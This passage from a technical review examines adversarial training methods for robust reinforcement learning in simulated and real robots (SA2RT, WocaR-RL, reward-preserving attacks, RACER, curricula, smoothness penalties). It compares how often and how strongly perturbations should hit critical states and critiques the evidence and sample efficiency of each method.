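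At each step, the adversary outputs a change $\delta_s$ to the observation, a change $\delta_a$ to the action, and a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

$$\tilde s = s + b\,\delta_s, \qquad \tilde a = a + b\,\delta_a$$

The robot observes $\tilde s$ instead of s, chooses an action a, and carries out $\tilde a$. If b is 0, it sees the true state and carries out the action it chose. If b is 1, the adversary alters both the observation and the action. These changes are small. For example, the adversary can shift a joint-angle reading by up to 0.015 radians and change a joint's torque by up to 5%. The adversary can use information that the robot lacks, such as the friction of the ground, to decide when to intervene.

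The design begins with a limit on the number of attacked steps per episode. Zhang, Cao and colleagues then replace the limit with a charge λ for each attack, so that the adversary maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t)\right] - \lambda \sum_t b_t$$

Behzadan and Hsu's adversary, which was penalized for each attack, worked in much the same way, but they used it to test agents that had already been trained. Here $\hat R$ rewards the adversary for making the robot fall, tilt or shake. In the listed settings, the adversary earns 1 for a fall and loses 0.1 for each attack, so if falls were the only source of reward, it would gain nothing by using more than ten attacks to cause one.

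Training goes as follows:

1. The robot's policy learns its task in the ordinary way.
2. The trainer fixes that policy and trains the adversary against it for 100 iterations.
3. The trainer fixes the adversary and trains the robot's policy under its attacks for 100 iterations.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

RARL alternates in the same way, but its adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward. In SA2RT, the adversary maximizes its own expected reward minus the robot's. Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that an adversary in a strict zero-sum game may stop improving, leaving the robot overfitted to a weak attack.

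The adversary learned to attack selectively, more often on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and more often during dances than during simple walking. When a robot walked from flat ground towards a staircase, the adversary attacked a few times as the robot prepared to climb, and the robot fell.

### Fewer attacks or better-placed ones?

Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared four kinds of training. The first used no perturbations. The second, domain randomization, drew random perturbations from the same ranges that the adversary can use. The third used a "persistent" adversary, which learns its perturbations but applies them at every step, so it is a form of blanket perturbation with p = 1. The fourth was SA2RT. The table shows how often robots trained in three of these ways completed their tasks in simulation.

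| Training | Success under random perturbations | Success under selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random perturbations | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective attack | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The last column is impressive, but Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't state whether they trained a new adversary against the finished SA2RT robots. If they reused the one from training, 95.7% measures resistance to an attack the robots had already trained against, and a different adversary might do much more damage. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested 432 settings of one learned attack against six defences and found that the settings that did the most damage to one defence were mostly not the ones that did the most damage to another.

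SA2RT's walking robots gained this resistance without losing ordinary performance. In tests without perturbations, they missed their commanded velocity by an average of 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.25 for robots trained with random perturbations. In tests with random perturbations, the errors were 0.21 and 0.28 respectively.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained walking policies under selective attack and under constant attack, at four perturbation sizes. As the size increased, reward fell more slowly for the policies trained under selective attack. These policies also lost less reward in an unperturbed simulation, where the policies trained under constant attack lost even more than those trained with random perturbations. Zhang, Cao and colleagues explain that constant attack changes which states the robot visits in training, which makes it too cautious when little is disturbing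 it. Nakanishi and colleagues saw similar pessimism in one of their methods when the adversary attacked constantly.

It isn't clear which attacker each policy faced in the first of these two tests. If each faced the adversary it trained against, the policies trained under constant attack had the harder test, because their adversary was stronger. This problem doesn't affect the unperturbed test, which has no attacker.

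Another difficulty with both tests is that the selective adversary attacks fewer steps as well as different ones. Nakanishi and colleagues raised the nominal return of their half-cheetah agents by halving the adversary's presence, without selecting states. The lower rate of attack could therefore account for some or all of SA2RT's advantage in unperturbed conditions. An experimenter could test this by training another group of robots with the same kind of learned perturbations, applied at random steps but as often as the selective adversary attacks. If that group did just as well, the choice of states wouldn't matter.

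On the movement-copying task, Zhang, Cao and colleagues raised the charge λ from 0.001 to 0.1, which made attacks rarer and increased the robot's reward. Raising it further, to 10, made attacks rarer still but reduced the reward. At λ = 10, the charge for a single attack cancels the adversary's reward from ten falls, so the robot gets very little practice under attack. The best rate evidently lies between constant attack and almost none. But this doesn't settle whether selective perturbations work better, because changing λ affects both the number of attacks and their placement, and a blanket scheme might also do best at some intermediate rate.

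### Results on the physical robot

Zhang, Cao and colleagues then tested walking policies on a real G1, with 50 attempts on each type of terrain.

| Terrain | Trained with random perturbations | Trained under selective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average success rate rose from 65.4% to 90.4%, a relative gain of 38%, which is close to the 40% given in the paper's abstract. The gains were largest on slopes and stairs, where we would expect a badly timed mistake to do the most harm. In a separate test, the robots had to copy a 120-second dance. The one trained with random perturbations lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the one trained under selective attack finished the dance, with 32% less error in its joint positions.

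These are large improvements on real hardware, and they are hard to attribute to a lenient attacker because the tests had no attacker. But neither test included a robot trained against the persistent adversary. The tests show that training against a learned, selective adversary can work better than training with random noise, while only the simulations compare it with blanket adversarial training.

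### The adversary's own steps

As with RARL, half of the environment steps in SA2RT's alternating phase don't train the robot, if every iteration collects the same number of steps. The settings list 6,000 total iterations for walking and 10,000 for copying movements. If those totals cover both players, the robot's policy trained for 3,000 and 5,000 iterations respectively, in addition to its ordinary training beforehand.

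Whether this overhead is a disadvantage of selective perturbation depends on the alternative. A persistent adversary also has to learn, so the overheads are roughly equal if both adversaries train for equally long. The selective one might need longer, because Fan and colleagues found that a tight limit on perturbations makes an adversary harder to train. FGSM, however, needs no training. If a robot needed 10 million steps of FGSM attacks in every state to become robust, SA2RT would save samples only if it made the robot equally robust in fewer than 5 million of the robot's own steps, because training the adversary would take the same number again.

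Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't report environment steps for their baselines, or how many steps any method needs to reach a given level of robustness. They also don't state whether the robots trained with random perturbations received as much training as the SA2RT robots, which had a second training phase. Their results therefore measure final robustness but not sample efficiency. They may have had little reason to measure sample efficiency, since they trained in Isaac Gym, a simulator in which environment steps take little compute.

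Selective attack could still save samples by keeping episodes going. The robot makes 50 decisions per second, so ten seconds of flat ground before a staircase take 500 steps. If a constant attack has a 0.2% chance of toppling the robot at each step, the robot reaches the stairs in only 37% of episodes, and training takes about 860 steps on flat ground for every arrival. If the adversary attacked only on the stairs, each arrival would take 500. The saving would have to be large, though, to exceed the samples needed to train the adversary.

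### Weighting critical states in the network update

A trainer can also put more pressure on critical states without corrupting any of the agent's experience. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, do this as part of a method called WocaR-RL, which also estimates the agent's return under the worst possible attack. The agent learns from true observations. At each network update, the algorithm considers the observations $\tilde s$ that an attacker could substitute for s, finds the one that would change the agent's behaviour most, and penalizes that change. Earlier methods apply this smoothness penalty equally to every state in a batch. Liang and colleagues multiply it by a weight w(s):

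$$L_{reg} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w(s_t)\,\max_{\tilde s_t} D\big(\pi(s_t),\pi(\tilde s_t)\big)$$

D is the distance between the agent's action probabilities for the two observations. If D is 0.1 in a state with a weight of 8 and in another with a weight of 1, the first state adds 0.8 to the sum and the second adds 0.1.

This method does not perturb the agent while it is acting, so strictly it is neither blanket nor selective perturbation. But its two penalties differ in a similar way, because the unweighted penalty applies equally to all the states the agent visits, while the weighted one concentrates on some of them.

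The general definition of w(s) is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the state. When Liang and colleagues computed it for a DQN agent playing Pong, the state with the highest weight had the ball close to the agent's paddle. PPO, the algorithm they used for simulated robots, learns V(s) but no ordinary Q-values, so for PPO Liang and colleagues use

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a \underline{Q}(s,a)$$

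where $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action a and an attacker does its worst at every later step.

The two definitions can give different results for the same state. Suppose a robot expects a return of 10 whatever it does now, but later attacks would reduce that to 4. The gap between its ordinary Q-values is 0, so the state doesn't matter by the first definition, but its weight by the second is 10 − 4 = 6. The PPO weight therefore reflects danger further ahead as well as the importance of the current decision. Both definitions also take the minimum over all actions, including those that no allowed perturbation could make the agent choose.

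Liang and colleagues tested the weight by removing it from WocaR-RL and, separately, adding it to SA-PPO, an older method with a uniform smoothness penalty. They measured returns on four simulated robots (hopper, half-cheetah, ant and a two-legged walker), with no attack and under several kinds of attack. They report that the weight made both methods more robust on all four. On half-cheetah, it helped most against the two attacks that train an adversary by reinforcement learning. The results appear only in charts, without numbers for the size of the gain.

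This comparison is cleaner than SA2RT's in one respect. The weight affects only the network update, so adding it uses no extra environment steps, and there is no adversary whose training steps could go uncounted. It does take some computing time, since finding the lowest Q-value among continuous actions requires a search. Assuming that Liang and colleagues trained both versions for equally long, the ablation shows a gain in robustness for the same number of samples. They also report that WocaR-RL as a whole saves samples, but they attribute those savings to doing without a learned adversary.

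Any benefit from the weights might come from their average size rather than their pattern. If the weights average 5, the penalty becomes five times as strong overall, and a uniform penalty of that strength might have helped just as much. Liang and colleagues normalize the weights for DQN, but their pseudocode for PPO doesn't show this step. Read literally, it also multiplies the penalty by the weight twice. This explanation is less likely for SA-PPO, because they had already tried five strengths of the uniform penalty, from 0.01 to 1, and kept the best.

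### A weight that the code leaves out

Andam and colleagues compared the published descriptions of several robust training methods with their implementations. They found that the existing code for WocaR-RL doesn't include the state weight, so a reader can't settle such questions by looking at the code.

This doesn't show that the ablation was wrong, since Liang and colleagues may have run it with a version they didn't release. But nobody can repeat it with the released code or check how they scaled the weights. It's also unclear whether they used the weight to get WocaR-RL's main results. Anyone who has since used the released code as a baseline has probably tested WocaR-RL with a uniform penalty. The claim that weighting critical states improves robustness therefore depends on one set of charts from the people who proposed the weight.

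Andam and colleagues wrote their own implementation, and their pseudocode includes the weight. They retested WocaR-RL and five other methods on three simulated robots, training each for 2 million steps. But this probably didn't test the weight either. The weight only has an effect through the smoothness penalty, which they left out of methods that earlier work had combined with it, so that they could isolate what each method contributes. A useful replication would train three groups of agents for the same number of steps: one with the weighted penalty, one with a uniform penalty of the same average strength, and one with the same weights assigned to states at random.

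### Attacks that select parts of an observation

Selection can also mean choosing which components of an observation to change. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, developed an attack of this kind. (They are a different group from the one behind SA2RT.) The attack resembles FGSM, but a learned mask M marks each component as critical (1) or redundant (0), and the size of the change depends on the mask:

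$$\delta = \eta\,\big[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1-M(s))\big]\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J)$$

With η = 0.1 and β = 0.7, critical components such as the joint angles of one leg might move by 0.07, and the rest by 0.03. At β = 0.5, all components move by the same amount.

The attack sets β automatically, from the average size of the gradient in each group of components:

$$\beta = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar g_{critical}}{\bar g_{critical}+\bar g_{redundant}}\right)$$

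The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the sigmoid function σ keeps β between 0.5 and about 0.73, although Zhang, Duan and colleagues write that β approaches 1 when the critical components dominate. The critical components can therefore move at most about 2.7 times as far as the others, which makes the selection fairly mild.

The attack also perturbs every step, so its timing matches blanket perturbation with p = 1, and only the perturbation size varies between components. Zhang, Duan and colleagues report that training against it made agents more robust, but even a large gain in final robustness wouldn't show whether to leave some states unperturbed. A sample count would also have to include the adversary's training. The mask learns by reinforcement learning from fresh episodes against a fixed agent, so those steps don't train the agent.

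*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the same group, introduces a second attack, STAR, built around the same mask. Its motivating example is a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. When the perturbation was spread evenly over the robot's observation, the robot strayed a little but still reached the goal. When the same total perturbation was concentrated on what lay in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never got there. This is good evidence that where an attacker places a perturbation within an observation can matter a great deal, though it is a single example with a hand-chosen pattern.

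STAR also tries to make the agent visit a wider range of states, on the theory that an agent is easier to harm when its visits are more dispersed. The mathematical argument for this is flawed because it measures the effect of an attack by adding up the changes in each action's probability. The probabilities sum to 1 both with and without the attack, so the changes always sum to 0. As printed, the paper's condition for guaranteed success therefore holds only if the attack leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Dispersion may still help an attacker, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

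Zhang, Duan and colleagues present STAR as a way to evaluate trained agents rather than as a training method. If someone trained agents with it, the mask would concentrate perturbations on a few components of each observation, but the dispersion objective would spread the agent's practice over more states, including many that aren't critical.

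## Should critical states be perturbed more or less than others?

SA2RT and the weighted penalty in WocaR-RL put more pressure on critical states than on others. Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that an evenly spread attack is wasted on states where the robot is stable and misses those where it is vulnerable. Two papers from 2026 seem to advise the opposite. They recommend weaker attacks where the agent is most fragile, because the agent learns nothing from an attack that makes failure certain.

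### Keeping part of the reward within reach

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a narrow bridge. On open ground, many nearby positions lead to similar outcomes, so an attacker can hide almost everything from the agent and the agent can still recover. If the attacker does this while the agent is on the bridge, the agent will almost certainly fall, however long it trains. If there is a slightly longer route, attacks at the approach to the bridge can teach the agent to take it, but if the agent has to use the bridge, attacks there must stay weak enough for it to cross.

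Their rule limits an attack by the return that it leaves achievable. Let $Q_{nom}(s,a)$ be the best possible return after action a in state s without an attack, and $Q_{worst}(s,a)$ the best possible return under the most damaging attack allowed. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving if

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q_{worst}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_{nom}(s,a) - Q_{worst}(s,a)\right]$$

where $Q_{\xi}$ is the best return that an agent could achieve by adapting to ξ. If the nominal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, the threshold is 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. An attack that leaves 75 achievable satisfies the rule, and one that leaves 60 breaks it. At α = 0 the rule allows every attack, and at α = 1 it allows only attacks that cost a well-adapted agent nothing.

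No one can calculate the best adapted return for a neural network agent, so the practical algorithm substitutes a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it. For attacks on observations, each step of training goes as follows:

1. A gradient method similar to FGSM finds the direction in which to change the observation.
2. A critic, which is a network that takes a state and a perturbation size as inputs, estimates the return for 40 candidate sizes, assuming that later attacks keep to the rule.
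3. Another critic estimates the return without attacks and under constant attack at the maximum size. These two estimates give the threshold.
4. The algorithm finds the largest candidate size whose estimated return meets the threshold.
5. It draws the actual size at random, in such a way that 99% of draws fall below that limit, and perturbs the observation.
6. The agent acts, and the step goes into a buffer from which both critics learn.

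The table below gives invented estimates for two states that share the threshold of 68. (The estimates start at 80 rather than 100 because attacks continue at later steps.)

| Perturbation size now | Estimated return, open ground | Estimated return, bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 79 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 76 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 72 | 22 |

The perturbation limit is 0.3 on open ground and 0.05 on the bridge. This is still blanket perturbation with p = 1, because the adversary perturbs every step and only the size of the perturbation depends on the state.

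The rule doesn't set a smaller perturbation limit just because a state has a lot at stake. Suppose an attack keeps one size until the end of the episode, and the return falls in proportion to that size. In a state where the largest attack cuts the return from 100 to 20, the return reaches the threshold of 68 at 40% of the maximum size. In a state where the largest attack cuts it from 100 to 90, the threshold is 96, which the return also reaches at 40%. The limits differ only if the damage begins at a smaller attack size in one state than in the other, as it does on the bridge.

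The choice of α also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose a bridge has a nominal value of 100 and a worst-case value of 20, while a detour has values of 90 and 60. If attacks push both routes down to their thresholds at α = 0.6, the bridge is worth 68 and the detour 78, so the agent learns to take the detour. At α = 0.9, the bridge is worth 92 and the detour 87, so it learns to cross the bridge. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues show that, apart from a correction term, the agent switches to the safer route when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in nominal return. If the maximum perturbation size is so large that the attacker can ruin both routes completely, their worst-case values are equal and the agent has no reason to prefer the detour at any α above zero.

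They also tested the standard worst-case method, which has no such limit, in a small grid world where the algorithm knew the rules. The method was so pessimistic that the agent avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached it.

### The half-cheetah experiment

In their main experiment, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues trained half-cheetah agents for 20 million steps without attacks and then for 30 million under attack, with three random seeds per setting. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 kept a high return over a wide range of perturbation sizes, and 0.6 worked best.

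Two simpler schemes served as baselines. Agents trained with perturbations of one constant size resisted attacks of that size but coped poorly with much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained with sizes drawn uniformly at random were robust over a wider range. The reward-preserving agent at α = 0.6 outperformed both, with and without an attack. In further tests, including some with other ways of choosing the perturbation's direction, some of the simpler agents did slightly better than it at particular sizes but worse under stronger attacks or without an attack.

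The comparison doesn't show that matching the perturbation size to the state caused the improvement. The reward-preserving attack draws its sizes from an exponential distribution, so the average draw is only about 22% of the limit. With a maximum of 0.3, the average size is at most 0.065, whereas an even draw between 0 and 0.3 averages 0.15. The exponential distribution also produces a few very strong attacks among many weak ones. A trainer could use the same distribution in every state, without using the critic. If the resulting agent did equally well, the mixture of sizes would explain the gain. Tuning also differed, with a search over three settings for the reward-preserving method and mainly over the perturbation size for the simpler ones.

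The experiment doesn't test sample efficiency either, because it compares agents after long training and doesn't count how many steps each method needs to reach a given return under attack. The total of 50 million steps is also large for this robot; Nakanishi and colleagues trained theirs for 1 million. The design does have one advantage in samples over RARL and SA2RT, because the critics learn from the same steps as the agent and don't need separate episodes. It takes extra computing time, mostly to evaluate the candidate sizes.

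### An adversary that pays when the agent is in danger

RACER, the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, uses physical forces instead of false observations. Wu, Zhang and colleagues built it on QARL, a version of RARL whose adversary acts almost at random at first and becomes more purposeful during training. They changed the adversary's reward to

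$$r_{adv} = -\left(r + R(s)\right)$$

where r is the agent's reward and R(s) is a measure of risk. R(s) adds up how far the robot has gone past certain limits, each with its own weight. For a two-legged walker, the risk rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, when the body leans, and when the speed exceeds 2.

Suppose all the weights are 1, and the walker earns 0.8 for an upright step and 0.1 for a step while toppling. An adversary that receives the negative of this reward gets −0.8 and −0.1, so it gains 0.7 by toppling the walker. If the toppling walker's torso is 0.3 too low and its posture is 0.3 short of upright, R(s) is 0.6. RACER's adversary then gets −0.7, so it gains only 0.1. With large enough weights, toppling the walker would reduce the adversary's reward.

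Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as a weaker attack in risky states. The formula produces this only indirectly, because the penalty depends on the state and not on the force. Once the walker is toppling, the adversary receives the same penalty for that step whether or not it pushes. The penalty does give it less reason to bring the walker into danger, and with large enough weights the adversary would get more reward by pushing the walker upright again. SC-RARL, an older method that Schott and colleagues describe in their survey, penalizes large forces instead, but equally in every state. Multiplying the risk by the size of the force would come closer to what Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe.

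Their measure of risk is also rather loose. It counts any lean by the walker as risky, and it applies a speed limit even when the task is to run, so the speed term penalizes the adversary when the agent is doing well.

They tested the main idea on Walker-Run, a running task, with five seeds for each of three adversaries. One adversary weakened its attack in risky states, another strengthened it there, and the third ignored risk. The agent earned the highest return, with the least variation, against the adversary that weakened its attack. Strengthening the attack destabilized training and lowered the final return. This is the most direct evidence that weakening the attack in risky states can help, but it comes from one task. The risky states were also defined as those near failure, which need not have the largest gaps between Q-values.

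For a final test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

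RACER has the highest average on every task, but the spreads overlap. Its lead over QARL is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference on Walker-Run and about 0.4 times on Hopper-Stand, so chance could account for either. RACER also includes a second change, a penalty that stops the two networks that estimate its Q-values from drifting apart, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributes.

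In an ablation, the risk term mainly sped up early learning, while the penalty on disagreement mainly made training steadier. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured progress by the average return in simulations with altered physics, such as different masses or friction, without an adversary. Their settings imply 500,000 training steps for the agent (200 iterations of five 500-step episodes) and as many again for the adversary. The full method pulled ahead of its competitors during the first 50 to 80 iterations, or the agent's first 125,000 to 200,000 steps. This suggests easing off saves samples early in training, though the researchers don't report how many steps each version needs to reach a fixed score.

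Such a saving may come from collecting fewer samples after a fall. If a walker falls at step 100 of a 500-step episode and the adversary keeps it down, 80% of the episode's samples show it on the ground. Wu, Zhang and colleagues plotted states from training and found that RARL's walker was often low, tilted and nearly motionless, whereas RACER's was mostly upright and moving steadily. But an agent that rarely comes close to falling gets little practice in regaining its balance.

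### Changing the strength over time

A trainer can also vary the strength of the attack over the course of training. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, do this with a method called A2P-SAC. It mixes the adversary's action ā into the agent's action a:

$$a' = (1-m)\,a + m\,\bar a$$

The mixing weight m starts at 0.1 and changes during training:

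$$m \leftarrow m + c\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar d - d)\,\sigma(|\bar d - d|)$$

Here d is the current distance between the two actions, $\bar d$ is its moving average, c is a step size and σ is presumably the sigmoid function. The algorithm uses a single weight for the whole of training, so it doesn't learn a separate strength for each state.

It is unclear which rule they meant to use. They write that the attack should weaken when the two actions are close together, but in the formula a distance below the average makes m larger, which strengthens the attack. Schott and colleagues describe the method as strengthening the attack when the agent performs well, but the agent's reward doesn't appear in the formula.

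Liu, Kuang and Wang trained agents on four simulated robots for 1 million steps each, with five seeds. On most of the robots, A2P-SAC kept the nominal return close to that of ordinary training, while a fixed mixing weight lowered it. They then tested each robot under 121 combinations of mass and friction, and A2P-SAC was more robust than the other two methods. It also did better than training with randomly chosen weights.

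A test of β, which controls how much of the old average $\bar d$ carries over at each step, casts doubt on the adaptive rule. At β = 1 the average stays at its starting value of zero, so the formula lowers m at every step until the adversary has no influence. On the hopper, the agent trained with β = 1 scored 2,566 under an attack on observations, compared with 2,621 for the best value of β, with standard deviations of about 800. If the code follows the printed formulas, an agent trained with almost no adversary did about as well as the best adaptive one.

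A curriculum moves training from easy conditions to hard ones. The simplest kind starts with small perturbations and gradually enlarges them. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik report that this works very badly for DQN agents on Atari games. An agent trained this way still lost Pong 21–0 when each pixel could change by 20 brightness levels out of 255. Their alternative trains several agents at each perturbation size, continues with the best one, and can skip sizes that this agent already withstands. The resulting agents won 21–0, or came very close, even at 25 levels.

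Much of that success may come from extra training. Each run takes 4.5 million frames. Going from 3 levels to 25 one level at a time takes 22 phases. At three runs per phase, that would be 297 million frames, 66 times as many as one ordinary run of adversarial training. Skipping reduces this total, but the method still gains robustness by using more samples.

Weak early attacks don't always help when the attacks are physical forces, either. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) compared attack schedules on 15 simulated control tasks. The table shows changes relative to agents trained without an adversary. The middle column is for return against a new adversary trained to attack the finished agent.

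| Training | Against a new adversary | In altered physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL, full force throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force increased as the agent improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Force increased steadily (CAT) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Purposefulness increased as the agent improves (QARL) | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Increasing the force as the agent improved did worse on both measures than using full force throughout. QARL keeps the full range of forces but controls how well the adversary uses them, through a temperature like the one in softmax exploration. It lowers the temperature, making the pushes less random, only while the agent's return stays above a set minimum. Random pushes partly cancel out, which may be why an agent early in training can cope with them even when each one is strong. But QARL's advantage is less certain than this table suggests, because it did no better than RARL on two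 of the four tasks that Wu, Zhang and colleagues used for their final test.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) still uses a curriculum, which gradually strengthens the perturbations to a drone's observations. The curriculum stops when the temporal-difference errors of two successive critics become similar enough.

These schedules change the attack in all states at once. Wu and Vorobeychik argue that adjusting the difficulty for individual inputs makes no sense in reinforcement learning, because success depends on the policy's total reward, not its response to one input. Reward-preserving attacks address this objection with a critic that estimates how a perturbation in one state affects the return from that state onwards.

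### Can both kinds of advice be right?

The conflict partly disappears if we separate states where the agent is vulnerable from states where it can no longer recover. SA2RT's adversary attacked a robot that was preparing to climb stairs. The robot was still upright, so a measure like RACER's would probably have rated the risk as low and allowed the attack. RACER discourages its adversary from keeping a toppling robot in danger. SA2RT's adversary has little incentive to do that either, because it is penalized for every attack and gains little by attacking a robot that will fall anyway. Both adversaries may therefore attack mostly before the outcome is decided.

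This doesn't resolve the case of the bridge. An agent that has just stepped onto it is steady and can still succeed, so SA2RT's adversary would have an incentive to attack there, while the reward-preserving rule would weaken the attack. The better choice depends on whether the agent can learn to withstand the attack, which its current failures may not predict well. SA2RT's attack defeated all the ordinary robots but few of those trained against it. If both groups faced an equally strong attack, it evidently left most of the reward achievable for an adapted agent, as the definition of a reward-preserving attack requires. But the practical algorithm for reward-preserving attacks evaluates them using a copy of the current agent. When the return collapsed, it would have reduced the attack's size, which might have delayed the training that eventually worked.

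SA2RT changes how often the adversary attacks, while the reward-preserving method changes how strongly. A trainer could do both, for example by perturbing the agent on every step of the bridge but only at size 0.05. If the agent learns as much from a weak perturbation as from a strong one, this requires no extra samples. If it learns half as much, it needs twice as many useful perturbations and so twice as many steps. None of these studies varied frequency and size separately in critical states, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

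Timing may explain some of the disagreement. RACER's risk term helped most in early training, when the agent falls often and has few good episodes to learn from. SA2RT starts with a robot that can already do its task. But the half-cheetah agent had 20 million steps of ordinary training before it faced reward-preserving attacks, so protecting inexperienced agents can't be the whole explanation. A trainer could start with a high α and lower it as the agent improves. With values of 100 and 20, the threshold would fall from 92 at α = 0.9 to 44 at α = 0.3. Gradually increasing the force gave poor results, which is a reason to test this schedule before relying on it.

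The kind of perturbation also matters because, as Schott and colleagues point out, a false observation directly affects one decision, while a physical disturbance changes the states that follow. A robot that misreads a joint angle can read it correctly at the next step, but one that has been knocked over has to get up again. Perturbing less near failure should therefore matter more when the adversary uses forces, as RACER's does. But this difference doesn't explain the conflicting advice. The reward-preserving experiment changed only observations and still favoured limits that depend on the state, while SA2RT's adversary alters both actions and observations and concentrates its attacks.

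An experiment could test the distinction between vulnerable and unrecoverable states. The experimenter would save the simulator's state just after a perturbation takes effect, run the best available agent from there without further attacks, and record how often it recovers. One group of agents would then train with perturbations in critical states from which recovery is likely, a second with perturbations in critical states from which it is unlikely, and a third with perturbations at random steps. All three would receive the same number and size of perturbations per episode. If recoverability explains the conflict, the first group should reach a given return under attack in the fewest environment steps, and the second might need even more than the third. The steps used in the recovery runs would have to count towards the total.

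## Can an agent become robust without extra environment steps?

A trainer can calculate how small changes to recorded observations would have altered the agent's behaviour, as with WocaR-RL's weighted penalty, instead of perturbing the agent while it acts. This takes computing time but no environment steps, so the trainer can do it for every state the agent visited.

### Penalizing changes in behaviour

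Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues made an early case for this approach in 2020, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They first tried blanket perturbation on simulated robots, with p = 0.5 and p = 1, and got poor results. Their agents learned with PPO, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and less likely when they turn out worse. Each hopper agent trained for 2 million steps and each humanoid agent for 10 million. The attacked return in the table is the lowest average under five attacks.

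| Training | Hopper, nominal | Hopper, attacked | Humanoid, nominal | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 3,168 | 733 | 5,271 | 884 |
| Blanket, p = 0.5 | 174 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| Blanket, p = 1 | 6 | 4 | 141 | 113 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,704 | 1,224 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

DQN agents on Atari games showed a similar contrast. When an attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level, an agent trained for 6 million frames at p = 0.5 lost Pong 21–0, while an agent trained with the penalty for the same number of frames won 21–0.

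These failures don't prove that blanket perturbation has to fail. The adversary in the PPO runs looked for observations with a low estimated value V(s), and Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that such an observation need not lead the agent to a bad action. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) again trained a hopper against an adversary of this type. The hopper's nominal return was a respectable 2,755, but its attacked return was only 291, compared with 636 for an agent that had never trained under attack. Nakanishi and colleagues' agents did become more robust at p = 1, with a different learning algorithm and a different adversary.

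The penalty, called SA-Reg, is the one that WocaR-RL later weighted by state. It applies to the largest change in behaviour that any allowed substitute $\tilde s$ for the observation s can cause. A theorem links this change to the return an attacker can take away. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the original constant. With their correction, the loss of return satisfies

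$$J_{nominal} - J_{attacked} \le \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\tilde s} D_{TV}\big(\pi(s),\pi(\tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

where $R_{max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent gives to any set of actions under the two observations. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 20,000, while the return can't exceed 100. The theorem therefore guarantees something only if attacks shift the agent's probabilities by less than 0.005 on average. It gives a reason to penalize such shifts, but no useful limit on the damage.

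An agent can also be too smooth. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which an adversary can make any state look like any other. The best ordinary policy earns 100 without the adversary and 0 against it. A policy that tosses a coin in every state earns 50 either way, because it acts the same way whatever state it sees. Too heavy a penalty can push real agents towards this kind of policy. In the 2021 experiments, the hopper's nominal return fell from 3,705 at the best penalty weight to 1,436 at the largest.

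### Covering every small change at once

To apply the penalty, the trainer has to find the worst substitute for each observation. Plain gradient search can't start from the true observation, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. Adding noise lets the search start, but the search may still miss the worst case. Trying all the extreme cases is infeasible for a robot like Ant, since moving each of its 111 observed numbers up or down by η gives 2¹¹¹ combinations.

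The alternative is to pass a whole range of inputs through the network. Take a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units:

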